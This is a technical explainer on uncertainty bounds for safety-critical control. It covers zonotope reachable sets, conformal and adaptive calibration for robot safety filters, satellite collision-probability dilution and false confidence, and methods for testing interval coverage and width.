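This conclusion applies to the real aircraft only if the model's sets contain everything the aircraft can do. If gusts actually reach 0.15 m, the deviation after ten seconds can be 3.9 m, and a safety check based on 2.6 m cannot guarantee safety. Lützow and colleagues therefore fit the disturbance to measurements to find the smallest reachable sets that contain every recorded output. They also prove that models with this property retain it when connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. For a system with four parts that each come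 in three versions, engineers can then analyse 12 parts separately instead of 81 complete systems.

### Why boxes grow when the true set does not

Bounds in several dimensions can grow even when there is no disturbance and the motion doesn't amplify errors. Suppose each step rotates a two-dimensional state by 45°, and the starting set is a square with a half-width of 1 m. Rotation doesn't change the square's size, but a program that can store only boxes aligned with the axes has to enclose the tilted square in a box with a half-width of √2 m, or about 1.41 m. The next step rotates this whole box, including corners the state can't reach, and needs an even larger box to enclose the result. After eight steps, the true square is back where it started, while the box has a half-width of 16 m. Engineers call this the wrapping effect.

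One remedy is to store a shape that can tilt. Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, work with zonotopes, which consist of a centre c and a list of vectors called generators:

all points c + β₁g₁ + … + βₕgₕ, with each βᵢ between −1 and 1.

The program rotates a zonotope exactly by rotating its centre and generators. To add a disturbance, it adds the disturbance's generators to the list. Suppose each rotation by 45° comes with a disturbance of up to 0.1 m in each coordinate. After eight steps, the zonotope has a half-width of 1.97 m, which is exact, compared with 19.6 m for repeated boxing.

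The list of generators keeps growing, however, so the program must regularly replace the zonotope with a simpler one that encloses it. It can enclose the surplus generators in a box, which brings back some of the wrapping effect, or lengthen the remaining generators until they cover the surplus ones. RAZeR estimates which option will add less width at the next step and chooses separately for each generator. For a step with matrix M, the cost of boxing a generator g is

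‖ |M|·|g| ‖₁ − ‖ M·g ‖₁,

where the bars make every entry positive and ‖·‖₁ adds up the sizes of the entries. For a 45° rotation, the cost is zero for a generator along an axis, which a box represents exactly, and 1.41 for the diagonal generator (1, 1).

The new zonotope encloses the old one whichever option RAZeR picks, so a poor choice adds width but doesn't make the bound invalid. Krsmanović and colleagues tested RAZeR on eleven scenarios with nonlinear systems. Its final sets were tighter than those of four established methods in almost all scenarios, and it took about 10% longer on average than the best of the four. It did worse on a few systems, which they attribute to inaccurate predictions of the next step.

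Ellipsoids also rotate without growing, and they need the same amount of memory at every step. But the sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so enclosing it in one after each disturbance adds some excess width. The covariance bound A/ω + B/(1 − ω), used earlier for errors with unknown correlation, also gives an enclosing ellipsoid if A and B are the shape matrices of the two ellipsoids being added.

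### Calibrating whole trajectories

Reachable sets require a firm limit on every disturbance. Engineers with recorded flights can use conformal calibration instead. For example, they can use it to build 20 intervals, one for each of the next 20 seconds, that together contain the aircraft's whole path with 95% probability.

With the union bound, the engineers would divide the 5% allowance for misses into 0.25% for each step, and they would need at least 399 calibration trajectories to get a finite interval for each step. They could instead record the largest error in each trajectory and calibrate on that. If the largest error is within the threshold, all the others are too, so the engineers don't need to divide the allowance and 19 trajectories are enough. To be 95% confident that the bounds from one particular calibration set meet the 5% allowance, they would need at least 2,394 trajectories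 for the first method and 59 for the second.

The two methods waste width in different ways. Suppose the model ignores a steady crosswind, so the error after k seconds is k times a constant drift. The drift varies between flights with a Gaussian distribution and a standard deviation of 0.1 m per second. With plenty of data, the half-widths would be:

| Method | After 1 s (m) | After 10 s (m) | After 20 s (m) |
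|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the allowance among steps | 0.30 | 3.02 | 6.05 |
| Largest error in each trajectory | 3.92 | 3.92 | 3.92 |
| Largest error after scaling | 0.20 | 1.96 | 3.92 |

Dividing the allowance makes every interval 54% wider than necessary, because it treats the 20 errors as separate chances of a miss when a single drift determines them all. Calibrating on the largest error gives every step the width needed only at the last step, so the first interval is 20 times too wide. Scaling solves both problems by dividing each error by the typical error at its step before taking the largest. The engineers must estimate those typical errors from other data, such as the training flights.

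If errors at different steps are instead independent with the same standard deviation, both basic methods give intervals of about ±3.02 standard deviations. Dividing the allowance then adds almost no width, but it still needs far more data.

Dividing the allowance lets the engineer decide where to be cautious. Calafiore simulated a planner that chooses the largest constant input for which the predicted output, plus a calibrated margin, stays below a limit for four steps. He tried three ways of dividing a total allowance of 22% and repeated the calibration 1,000 times, with 120 trajectories each time.

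| Where the allowance is larger | Average input | Chance of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Later steps | 0.349 | 1.7% |
| Equal at all steps | 0.333 | 1.2% |
| Earlier steps | 0.237 | 0.25% |

The output tends to be highest at the end, so the margin there affects the input most. Moving the allowance from the later steps to the earlier ones reduced the input by about a third and cut violations to about a seventh of their previous level. On average, only about 6% of trajectories left the intervals, so all three versions were more cautious than their stated allowance. Calibrating on the largest error gave slightly tighter intervals overall, but their width was the same at every step.

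Calibrated sets can be much smaller than worst-case ones. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) compares the two for a robot that works next to a person. The worst-case model, from the standard ISO 13855, assumes that the person can move at 2 m/s, so the radius of the set grows by a metre every half second. Sets calibrated on recorded human movements had a median volume 7.6 times smaller and missed in 1.6 of every 10,000 test cases. With values from a Gaussian formula instead of the calibrated ones, the system no longer met its target of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The calibrated sets rely on people moving as they did in the recordings, which they may not do if they trip or lunge to catch a falling tool.

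### Widths that adapt during operation

A robot that checks its predictions against what happens can adjust its intervals as it goes. Adaptive conformal inference does this by changing the working miss rate after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the last interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise. The next width is the quantile of past errors at level 1 − αₜ₊₁. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.04, which widens the interval, and a hit raises it by 0.01. One miss therefore cancels four hits, and the share of misses approaches 20% in the long run, whatever the sequence of errors.

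*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) quotes a limit on how far the share of misses can be from the target. With these settings, the limit is 17/T after T steps. After 1,000 steps, the share must be between 18.3% and 21.7%, but every interval could miss for the first 21 steps. The limit doesn't restrict when misses happen, so a robot could meet it even if all its misses came in the seconds before a collision.

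The starting width therefore matters. In *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start with intervals of zero width and widen them as errors come in. They simulated a ground robot and a quadrotor drone that had to get past an obstacle, with 100 runs for each of three kinds of noise. Without intervals, the ground robot never succeeded and the drone succeeded in 40 to 45% of runs. With adaptive intervals, both succeeded every time.

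Zhou and colleagues also compared symmetric intervals with asymmetric ones, which can extend further on one side. The ground robot's closest approach to the obstacle's edge was about 1.5% of the obstacle's radius with symmetric intervals and about 0.5% with asymmetric ones. Asymmetric intervals therefore allow a more direct path but leave less room for errors outside the intervals. 100 successful runs are still consistent with a collision rate of 3%.

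Starting from zero leaves the first few steps unprotected, so it is suitable only if the robot begins well away from danger. *CoCoNav* (2026), which is designed for robots that move through crowds, adapts the widths separately for each forecast step. Its update also responds to accumulated misses.

Cao and Bansal start at the maximum width and narrow the intervals only if the robot's predictions prove accurate. To calculate the maximum, they find the error that only a small share of steps exceed in each calibration trajectory, then calibrate on those values. If that share is zero, they are calibrating on each trajectory's largest error.

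### Acting on the pessimistic end

A planner uses a bound for safety by requiring that a plan remain safe even at the worst point in the set. The simplest way is to enlarge every obstacle by the radius of the bound. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) does something similar when the robot's own motion is uncertain. It calibrates how far real trajectories stray from predicted ones, then tightens the planning problem by that amount. Any plan that solves the tightened problem is safe in the real world with the stated probability, averaged over calibration sets.

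*Safe-Ballbot* (Vu and Nguyen, 2026) simulates a robot that balances on a ball and has to avoid moving obstacles. Some runs ended in collisions when the obstacles were assumed to keep a constant velocity. Enlarging the obstacles by conformal radii eliminated collisions in 30 random scenarios, but only reduced them in an endless run around a closed path. Thirty runs without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to 9.5%.

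Cao and Bansal also give the robot a fallback. Their robot uses a world model, a neural network that predicts how a compressed form of its camera images will change. A safety value V estimates how close the robot will come to failure if it acts as safely as it can from then on. The filter finds the lowest V among all states within the adaptive radius of the predicted one. If this value is above a threshold, the robot takes its planned action. Otherwise, a separate policy trained for safety takes over.

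In one simulation, the maximum radius was 2 and the threshold 0.15. Suppose V is 0.4 at the predicted state and drops by up to 0.2 for each unit of distance from it. At the full radius, the lowest possible value is 0, which is below the threshold, so the fallback takes over. Once accurate predictions reduce the radius to 1, the lowest possible value is 0.2 and the robot can act as planned.

Cao and Bansal first tested their filter on a simulated car with a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The rival filters failed to prevent a collision. One relied on disagreement among an ensemble of networks, which stayed low because all the networks made similar wrong predictions. Cao and Bansal's filter widened its set when the prediction errors rose, and it steered the car away in time.

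They then ran 480 trials on a real robot arm that had to use a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The trials replayed recorded throws, some successful and some not. When the images arrived late, the best rival filter rescued half as many of the failed throws as theirs did. In normal conditions, all the filters rescued a significant number. Their filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 to 18 for the others.

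The guarantee behind these results is weak. At the settings for the real arm, the theorem only guarantees with 75% probability that the fraction of steps where the error exceeds the radius is at most 45% plus 17/T. It also assumes that new trajectories resemble the calibration ones, which may not be true once the filter starts to intervene. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method has no formal safety guarantee, so the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

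Pessimism is also common in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act from recorded data and can't try anything new. The agent estimates the value of each action, which is the total reward it expects to follow. If it picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. Suppose one well-tested action has a true value of 1 and an estimation error with a standard deviation of 0.1, while ten rarely tried actions each have a true value of 0 and an error with a standard deviation of 1. The agent will pick a rarely tried action about 82% of the time.

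Scoring each action by a lower bound helps. If the agent subtracts two standard deviations from each estimate, the well-tested action scores about 0.8, and a rarely tried action needs an estimate above 2.8 to beat it. The agent then makes the wrong choice less than 3% of the time. But if one of the rarely tried actions has a true value of 2, twice that of the well-tested one, the agent will choose it only about a fifth of the time, and it will never discover the mistake because it can't collect more data.

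The penalties also add up over time. If each step counts 5% less than the one before, a penalty of 0.1 per step can reduce an action's value by 2. However, subtracting the same amount from every action's score doesn't change the ranking, so choosing an action mainly requires estimating which values are more uncertain. But checking a safety constraint requires the absolute size of the bound to be right.

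### When no action is permitted

The main objection to planning this way is that the bounds can grow until no plan can be guaranteed to stay within the safety limits. Suppose the aircraft in the first example must stay within 2 m of its path. The radius of its reachable set is 1.65 m after eight seconds and 2.08 m after nine, so a planner that looks nine seconds ahead finds no safe plan, even if the gusts are usually mild. The aircraft can't respond by stopping, as a ground robot would.

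This happened in Cao and Bansal's tests to a rival filter that treats unfamiliar states as unsafe. When they changed the conditions in a simulated robot-arm task, this filter had the fewest failures but often stalled the arm, leaving the task unfinished. Their own filter left more tasks unfinished than it did under normal conditions but still had the highest success rate. They argue that an unfinished task is better than a failure because the robot can try again. The trials on the real arm couldn't reveal stalling because they replayed recorded movements.

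Replanning removes much of the growth. The 2.6 m radius assumes that nobody corrects the aircraft's course for ten seconds. If the controller measures the deviation every second and steers back by 0.4 times that amount, the model becomes

x′ = 0.8x + w,

and the radius never exceeds 0.5 m. If the measurement itself can be off by 0.1 m, the limit is 0.7 m. The planner can rely on these future corrections when it makes the plan, as long as the aircraft can steer that hard. Simply looking fewer seconds ahead would also produce a permitted plan, but it could lead the aircraft into a position from which it can no longer go around.

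Sometimes the bound is stricter than safety requires. Bao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems*, point out that planners usually require a plan to be safe for every value in a prediction set, although the plan can still be safe when the true value lies outside the set. Suppose a robot must stop before it reaches a pedestrian. If the pedestrian is further away than the interval allows, the interval is wrong but the robot still stops in time. Bao and colleagues instead calibrate how much they must shrink the set of permitted actions to make all of them safe. With Gaussian errors, this reduces the robot's 95% margin from 1.96 to 1.64 standard deviations. They prove that their method always permits every action that the usual method permits.

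New data can also reduce the bound. *Safe Learning of Uncertain Environments* (Farokhi, Leong and colleagues, 2021) estimates the size of a disturbance while the robot operates and shrinks the safety margin as measurements accumulate. For a one-dimensional system with Gaussian noise and a 5% risk per step, one formula gives a margin of 3.3 estimated standard deviations after ten measurements and 2.75 after 100. Because the formula relies on Chebyshev's inequality, the margin never falls below 2.7, although 1.64 would be enough if the noise distribution were known exactly. Learning doesn't help a robot that has already stopped, since it collects no data about the places it avoids.

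If there is still no permitted action, the designers have to decide how to relax the constraint. Vu and Nguyen use soft constraints, which the planner can violate at a penalty, so the robot always has a plan, though it may be unsafe. Farokhi and colleagues suggest raising the permitted risk to the lowest level at which an action becomes available. The robot can then report that its next move has, say, a 12% risk by its own bound instead of the intended 5%, and a supervisor can decide whether to let it continue.

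## When a wider distribution makes danger look smaller

In the planning methods above, a wider bound made the robot more cautious because the plan had to be safe at every point inside the bound. Satellite operators often instead calculate the probability of a collision from the uncertainty in both orbits, and move the satellite if that probability exceeds a threshold. Under this rule, more uncertainty can lower the probability below the threshold, so that the operators don't move the satellite.

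Suppose two objects are about to pass each other at high speed. What matters is their distance apart in the plane perpendicular to their relative motion. Let R be their combined radius, D the estimated miss distance, and S the standard deviation of the estimate in each direction of that plane. They collide if the true distance is less than R. When R is much smaller than S, the probability density hardly changes across the collision circle, so the probability is roughly the circle's area, πR², times the density there:

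P ≈ (R²/2S²)·exp(−D²/2S²).

As S grows, the exponential rises towards 1 because a wider distribution reaches further towards the circle. But R²/2S² falls because the same total probability is spread over a larger area. Their product peaks at S = D/√2, and the decline beyond that is the probability dilution mentioned earlier. The table shows this for R = 10 m.

| S (m) | Probability if D = 200 m | Probability if D = 0 |
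|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.000007 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.00068 | 0.0050 |
| 141 | 0.00092 | 0.0025 |
| 400 | 0.00028 | 0.00031 |
| 1,000 | 0.000049 | 0.000050 |

In the last row, S/R is 100, so the computed probability can't exceed 1/(2 × 100²), or 5 × 10⁻⁵, even if the tracking data indicate a direct hit. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) reports that NASA's collision-risk team, CARA, treated probabilities above 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ as high risk. Once S/R exceeds about 34, the maximum probability, R²/2S², is below that threshold, and no data can produce a high-risk result. For two objects with a combined radius of 5 m, this happens when the uncertainty exceeds about 170 m. Balch and colleagues say that uncertainties are usually hundreds of metres, and kilometres for predictions more than a week ahead.

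The alarm becomes unreliable well before that point. If two objects are on a head-on course, the estimated distance D differs from zero only because of tracking errors, and exp(−D²/2S²) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The share of head-on collisions whose computed probability stays below a threshold T is therefore T divided by the highest possible probability, or 2T(S/R)². NASA now gives two thresholds for CARA, 10⁻⁷ for attention and 10⁻⁴ for mandatory mitigation.

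| S/R | Missed at 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | Missed at 10⁻⁴ | Missed at 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8% | 2% | 0.002% |
| 20 | 35% | 8% | 0.008% |
| 50 | all | 50% | 0.05% |
| 100 | all | all | 0.2% |

The lower threshold for action moves the S/R where the blind spot begins from 34 to 71 but doesn't remove the blind spot. The attention threshold would still alert analysts to nearly all the collisions in the last row, but the computed probability would never be high enough to require action.

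Dilution is correct when the orbits themselves vary. Balch and colleagues imagine a satellite that would certainly be hit if a faulty thruster didn't push it by a random amount in a random direction. The more the push varies, the more likely the satellite is to escape. Poor tracking data don't move the satellite, so they don't make it more likely to escape.

### False confidence

In an ordinary probability distribution, any probability not given to "collision" goes to "no collision". At an S/R of 100, the analyst will always be at least 99.995% confident that the satellite is safe, even when it is about to be hit. Balch and colleagues call this false confidence and prove that it affects every method that outputs an ordinary probability density.

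Let θ be the true value, X the data, and Bel(A) the probability that the method gives, after seeing the data, to the claim that θ lies in the set A. The false confidence theorem states that for any θ, and any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a set A that does not contain θ and for which

P(Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α) ≥ p.

In words, there is always some false claim to which the method will almost certainly assign a probability near 1. The outer probability is over new data sets drawn with θ fixed.

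The proof uses a height η that the density's peak stays below with probability at least p, and a region B around θ with volume α/η. Whenever the peak is below η, the probability inside B is at most η × α/η = α, so the probability outside B is at least 1 − α, even though θ is inside B. For the satellites, the peak density is 1/(2πS²) and the collision circle has area πR², which gives the same ceiling of R²/2S² as before.

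The theorem is often harmless in practice. If a landing camera's error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m, its density never exceeds 0.4 per metre. The claim "the offset is not within 6 cm of 3.2 m" will therefore always get a probability of at least 95%, even if the offset is exactly 3.2 m. This does no harm because nobody acts on such a claim. Balch and colleagues accept that analysts must check case by case whether the affected claims matter in practice. They do in satellite tracking, because the tiny region around the true value may be the region in which the satellites collide.

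As a safeguard, they propose the Martin–Liu validity criterion. For every α and every set A that does not contain θ, it requires

P(Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α) ≤ α.

A method that meets this requirement gives a false claim 99% belief at most 1% of the time. An ordinary probability density can't meet it, but a confidence region can if the analyst gives belief 1 − α to any claim that includes the whole region and zero to every other claim. A false claim can include the whole region only if the region doesn't contain θ, which happens with probability at most α. With poor data, "collision" and "no collision" can both have zero belief.

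### Moving when the regions overlap

Balch and colleagues turn this into a rule for operators, who draw an uncertainty ellipsoid around each object's predicted position and manoeuvre if the gap between the ellipsoids is smaller than the objects' combined radius. Ellipsoids of four standard deviations each contain the true position about 99.9% of the time. By the union bound, at least one of the two fails to contain it in no more than 0.227% of cases. The rule can miss a collision course only when this happens, so it misses at most 0.227% of real collision courses, provided the errors are Gaussian and unbiased. They add that this assumption may fail when the prediction is made too far ahead or from too few data.

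The cap is the same for every S, and widening the ellipsoid errs toward safety because it can create an overlap but not remove one. In two dimensions, a 95% region for the relative position is a circle with radius 2.45S. With R = 10 m and D = 200 m, the rule requires a manoeuvre for every S above 78 m.

The two rules are closely related. If R is small enough to ignore, the 95% circle reaches the collision point exactly when exp(−D²/2S²) is at least 0.05. This is the same as requiring the collision probability to be at least 5% of its maximum possible value at that S. The danger therefore comes from keeping the threshold fixed while S varies. Balch and colleagues also say that collision probability could work as a test statistic, but only with a new threshold for every encounter.

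The overlap rule requires many more manoeuvres. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, tried it on records of about 11,000 close approaches to twelve NASA spacecraft in 2017 and 2018. They counted the encounters that would have required action, looking only at those where S was already past the peak:

| Days before closest approach | Probability above 10⁻⁴ | Maximum probability above 10⁻⁴ | 95% region reaches the other object |
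|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 75 | 335 |
| 2 | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 3 | 59 | 111 | 378 |

Operators usually have to decide about two days ahead, when the overlap rule would require seven to eight times as many manoeuvres. Whether the regions were 90% or 99% made little difference. Each manoeuvre interrupts the satellite's work and can go wrong, for example if a thruster sticks.

The middle column uses a compromise proposed by Salvatore Alfano. If S is past the peak, the analyst shrinks it to the value that gives the highest probability for the same estimated distance. In the plane this maximum is R²/(eD²), or 0.00092 for the example above, whether S is 400 m or 1,000 m. The maximum never falls as S grows, but using it requires about twice as many manoeuvres as using the ordinary probability. It also doesn't cap the share of missed collisions, because D tends to be large when the data are poor.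 At an S/R of 100, only about 17% of head-on collisions would produce a maximum above 10⁻⁴. Hejduk and colleagues add that new tracking data usually change the estimated distance, which the method assumes stays the same.

### Whether the low probability is wrong

Hejduk and colleagues agree that a low probability from poor data is no evidence of safety and supports "no conclusion". But they think operators should leave a satellite where it is unless good data show a danger. When they wrote, about 95% of the debris large enough to destroy a satellite was too small to track, and operators launched anyway. They also expected a new radar to reveal many more small objects with poorly known orbits. They argue that it would be odd to start dodging these objects once they could be tracked, when everyone had already accepted the risk.

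This argument doesn't make the probability more informative, though it is a reasonable argument about how much to spend on safety. Whether an avoidable risk is too small to matter depends on how many manoeuvres it takes to prevent a collision, not on whether other risks are unavoidable.

A Bayesian can supply that number. The formula for P comes from a flat prior, which treats every relative position in the plane as equally likely before the tracking data arrive. If real encounters are spread that way and S is accurate, the probability is right on average, so one in 20,000 encounters with a computed probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵ ends in a collision. At an S/R of 100, following the 95% overlap rule would then mean about 63,000 manoeuvres for each collision prevented. A threshold of 10⁻⁴ makes sense if a collision does 10,000 times as much harm as a manoeuvre, and the overlap rule is far too cautious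 by that standard.

Both sides can therefore be right about the same encounter. At an S/R of 100, the method never gives a warning when a collision is coming, which is what Balch and colleagues measure, but a collision is very rarely coming when the method gives no warning, which is what the Bayesian measures. An operator who cares about total harm needs the Bayesian's figure, as long as the prior is right and the 10,000-to-1 ratio includes the harm that debris does to everyone else in orbit. Martin (2019), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, agrees that analysts should use genuine prior information when they have it, but objects to default priors that nobody believes. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, warn that adding up these probabilities over many encounters may not give the real long-term frequency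 of collisions, because the derivation of the probabilities relies on a questionable hidden assumption.

More tracking data help under either view, and Balch and colleagues recommend collecting them before deciding on a manoeuvre, if there is time. According to Hejduk and colleagues, a typical encounter starts with a low, diluted probability about a week ahead. As S shrinks, the probability rises to a peak and then usually drops sharply, so a low value a week ahead is not a reason to stop monitoring the encounter.

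### The reply from confidence distributions

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, agree that the Bayesian calculation is misleading here, but they do not accept that every distribution must be misleading. A confidence distribution looks like a posterior, but its one-sided intervals have exactly their nominal coverage. For the satellites, confidence in a collision is the probability of estimating a miss distance at least as large as D if the true distance were exactly R.

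In simulations of two objects with R = 2.00 and a true distance of 1.99, just close enough to collide, the Bayesian method became more confident that the objects would miss as the noise increased. The confidence distribution assigned more than 95% confidence to a miss in only about 5% of the data sets. In one example, with D = 5 and S = 2.5, the Bayesian 90% interval for the distance was 2.01 to 9.57, which excludes a collision. The interval from the confidence distribution was 0 to 8.63, which includes the true distance.

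The original team replied in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Martin, Balch and Ferson, 2021) that this works only for one-sided claims, such as "the distance is less than R". They conceded that satellite operators need only such claims. But in their simulations, where the true distance was 2, the confidence distribution tended to give high confidence to the false claim that the distance was either below 1.5 or above 2.5.

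Their remedy keeps the curve but changes how the analyst reads it. If C(d) is the confidence that the distance is at most d, the plausibility of d is 1 − |2C(d) − 1|. Belief in a claim is 1 minus the highest plausibility of any distance that contradicts it. Suppose C is 0.10 at 1.5 and 0.20 at 2.5, and the false claim is that the distance lies outside this range. Ordinary addition gives the claim a confidence of 0.10 + 0.80 = 0.90. The highest plausibility within the range is 0.40, so belief in the claim is only 0.60.

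In the satellite example, with R = 10 m, D = 200 m and S = 1,000 m, the confidence distribution assigns 98% to a collision, while the Bayesian calculation gives a probability of one in 20,000. The 98% would be absurd as a probability and makes sense only as a statement that the data provide almost no evidence against a collision.

### What operators use

Space agencies have kept the collision probability. NASA's *Appendix N. Pc Calculation Approaches* (2024) discusses the choice of this probability to measure compliance with the agency's requirements, and notes that the usual formulas can be wrong in a small fraction of encounters. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, complain that many proposals for replacing it cover only the theory and not what adoption would involve. Some alternatives keep the probability but adjust the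 uncertainty. Hejduk and Snow (2018), in *CA Risk Assessment Approaches*, list one from the French space agency, CNES, that rescales the covariance. Satcat, a commercial tracking service, reports Alfano's maximum alongside the ordinary probability when it detects dilution.

### When widening is safe

The Bayesian defence depends on S being accurate, so it doesn't justify padding it. Suppose S is really 100 m, R is 10 m and D is 200 m. The probability is 0.00068, which requires action under NASA's current threshold. If a cautious engineer reports S as 1,000 m instead, the calculated probability drops to 0.000049 and the satellite stays where it is, although the danger hasn't changed.

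Widening an interval is conservative for a decision only if, with everything else fixed, a rule that triggers caution at one width also triggers it at every larger width. Rules that check whether an interval touches a danger zone meet this condition, as do rules that enlarge obstacles by the radius of a bound. Under the max-min rule, enlarging a prediction set can never raise the guaranteed utility.

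When a rule uses a probability of danger, the effect of widening the distribution depends on the shape of the danger zone. A landing aircraft is in danger anywhere beyond 10 m from the centreline, so the zone has no outer edge. If the camera's estimate is 2 m, doubling σ from 4 m to 8 m raises the probability of danger from 2.4% to 23%. A larger σ always raises this probability as long as the estimate is inside the limit. A collision circle, however, is bounded, so a wide enough distribution puts nearly all its probability outside the circle, making a collision look unlikely. Balch and colleagues expect severe false confidence in other problems of this kind.

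A wider distribution can make it look safer to dig near a buried gas pipe. Suppose a neural network estimates the pipe's position from ground-radar scans, and a contractor may dig a trench 1 m wide, parallel to the pipe, if the probability that the pipe lies under it is below 5%. The network's best estimate puts the pipe directly under the trench, with a standard deviation of 2 m. The probability is then 20%, so the contractor has to survey first. If the soil is unlike anything in the training data, and a random prior correctly raises the standard deviation to 10 m, the probability falls to 4% and digging can start. Once the standard deviation exceeds about 8 m, the probability is below 5% wherever the network places the pipe. The random prior is meant to warn of unfamiliar inputs, but here it removes the need for a survey, even though it improves the uncertainty estimate.

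A rule based on the interval would have worked. With σ at 10 m, the 95% interval is about ±20 m and includes the trench, so the contractor would still have to survey. If the system must use probabilities, its designers can take the highest probability over all plausible values of σ rather than the probability at the largest σ. For a satellite with S between 100 m and 1,000 m, that gives 0.00092 instead of 0.000049, and adding more values to the range can never lower it. Designers can also test a rule before using it by holding the estimate fixed, increasing the width from almost nothing to far beyond realistic values, and checking whether the alarm ever turns off after it has come on.

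## Testing coverage and measuring wasted width

The basic test of an interval is to collect new cases, find the true values and count the misses. The cases have to be new because calibration fixes how many of its own examples fall inside the interval. With 100 calibration flights and a threshold at rank 91, the interval contains 91 of those 100 errors, whatever its coverage on new flights. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, therefore freezes the rule after calibration and tests it on a separate audit set of labelled cases.

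### Counting misses

Even a test without a miss doesn't show that the miss rate is zero. By the calculation that gave 59 runs for 95% coverage, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate p after 100 independent cases without a miss is the solution of

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which is 2.95%. For n cases without a miss, the bound is roughly 3/n. If there are r misses, it is the value of p at which the chance of r or fewer misses falls to 5%. Ten misses in 100 cases give a bound of about 16%, so a method that scores exactly 90% in such a test could really have 84% coverage.

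The table gives the number of cases needed to show, with 95% confidence, that coverage is at least the nominal level.

| Nominal level | Cases if there are no misses | Cases if there is one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

A method with no excess coverage will usually fail this test. If its real coverage is exactly 99.9%, it has a 5% chance of covering all 2,995 cases. At 99.95% the chance is 22%, and at 99.99% it is 74%. With Gaussian errors, going from 99.9% to 99.99% makes the interval 18% wider. An engineer who can't run a longer test may have to accept that extra width.

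A weaker test checks only whether there are too many misses to be consistent with the claimed coverage. An overconfident method can easily pass this test when there are few cases. For example, if a method with a claimed coverage of 99.9% really misses 1% of the time, it has a 74% chance of missing at most once in 100 cases. One miss is consistent with the claim, because a method that really had 99.9% coverage would have about a 10% chance of missing at least once.

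As Zwart points out, the binomial calculation applies to a fixed rule and a quantity chosen in advance. If an engineer tests ten methods, each on its own data, the chance that at least one of the ten bounds is too low can reach 40%. The method with the fewest misses may just have been lucky, so it needs another test on new cases.

### Looking inside the average

The next step is to count misses separately for groups that matter, such as dry and snowy runways. In an earlier example, an interval of ±2.02 m passed the overall test while covering only 38.7% of snowy approaches. But small groups produce false alarms. If a method has exactly 90% coverage in each of 20 groups and the test has 50 cases per group, there is a 39% chance that at least one group will show coverage of 80% or less. An engineer who finds one bad group among many should collect more cases from it before changing the method.

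The engineer should also group the cases by predicted uncertainty and count the misses in each group. Suppose the standard deviation of the camera's error is always 1 m, but the network predicts 0.5 m for a random half of the images and 2 m for the rest. Conformal calibration at 90% then gives intervals of ±1.28 m and ±5.13 m. The narrow intervals cover 80% of their cases and the wide ones cover almost all of theirs, so overall coverage is 90%. The average half-width is 3.2 m, but using ±1.64 m for every image would give the same coverage.

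This fault is dangerous because people and machines act on narrow intervals. If an aircraft uses the alert limit to land when the interval is narrow and go around when it is wide, one in five of the intervals it lands on misses the true value. An integrity diagram can reveal the fault.

### Comparing widths

Comparing widths makes sense only among methods that pass the coverage tests, since any method can become narrower by missing more often. Zwart compared three ways of setting the threshold, using twelve toxicity datasets where a prediction set could contain "active", "inactive", both or neither. Each method was supposed to reach 90% coverage with 90% confidence, so coverage should have fallen below 90% for at most 10% of calibration sets.

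| Method | Average coverage | Runs below target | Average labels per set | Sets with one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal rank | 91.7% | 30.5% | 1.41 | 52% |
| Stricter rank from the exact calculation | 95.1% | 6.8% | 1.54 | 40% |
| Stricter rank from a general inequality | 98.6% | 0.5% | 1.78 | 22% |

The ordinary rank gives the smallest sets but fails the requirement. The exact calculation and the general inequality both pass, but the exact calculation gives a single label almost twice as often. The extra labels from the general inequality are therefore excess width.

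The interval score combines width and misses in one number. For an interval from l to u, a true value y and a nominal level of 1 − α, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval),

where the distance is zero if y lies inside. Lower scores are better. At a nominal 90%, each metre by which the interval misses costs as much as 20 m of width.

On approach 7 in the table of ten runway approaches, the camera's error was 1.2 m. The ±1 m interval missed by 0.2 m, so its score is 2 + 20 × 0.2 = 6. The ±6 m interval contained the true offset but scores 12, which is worse because lower scores are better. On approach 9, where the error was 4.8 m, the ±1 m interval scores 78 and the ±6 m interval again scores 12.

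| Interval | Coverage | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 m | 60% | 12.8 |
| ±2 m | 90% | 9.6 |
| ±6 m | 100% | 12.0 |
| ±7 m | 100% | 14.0 |

Widening an interval by a small amount d on each side adds 2d to the score and subtracts (2/α)d for every miss. These changes cancel on average when the miss rate is α, so the average score is lowest for intervals with the stated coverage. In this table, any half-width from 1.8 m to 4.8 m gives the same score of 9.6, because exactly one case in ten lies outside the interval.

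An interval can score well and still be invalid. The ±1 m interval scores better than the ±7 m one despite missing four approaches out of ten. The score also penalizes misses at a fixed rate, which may be far too low for a landing system. The score is most useful for choosing among methods that have already passed the coverage tests.

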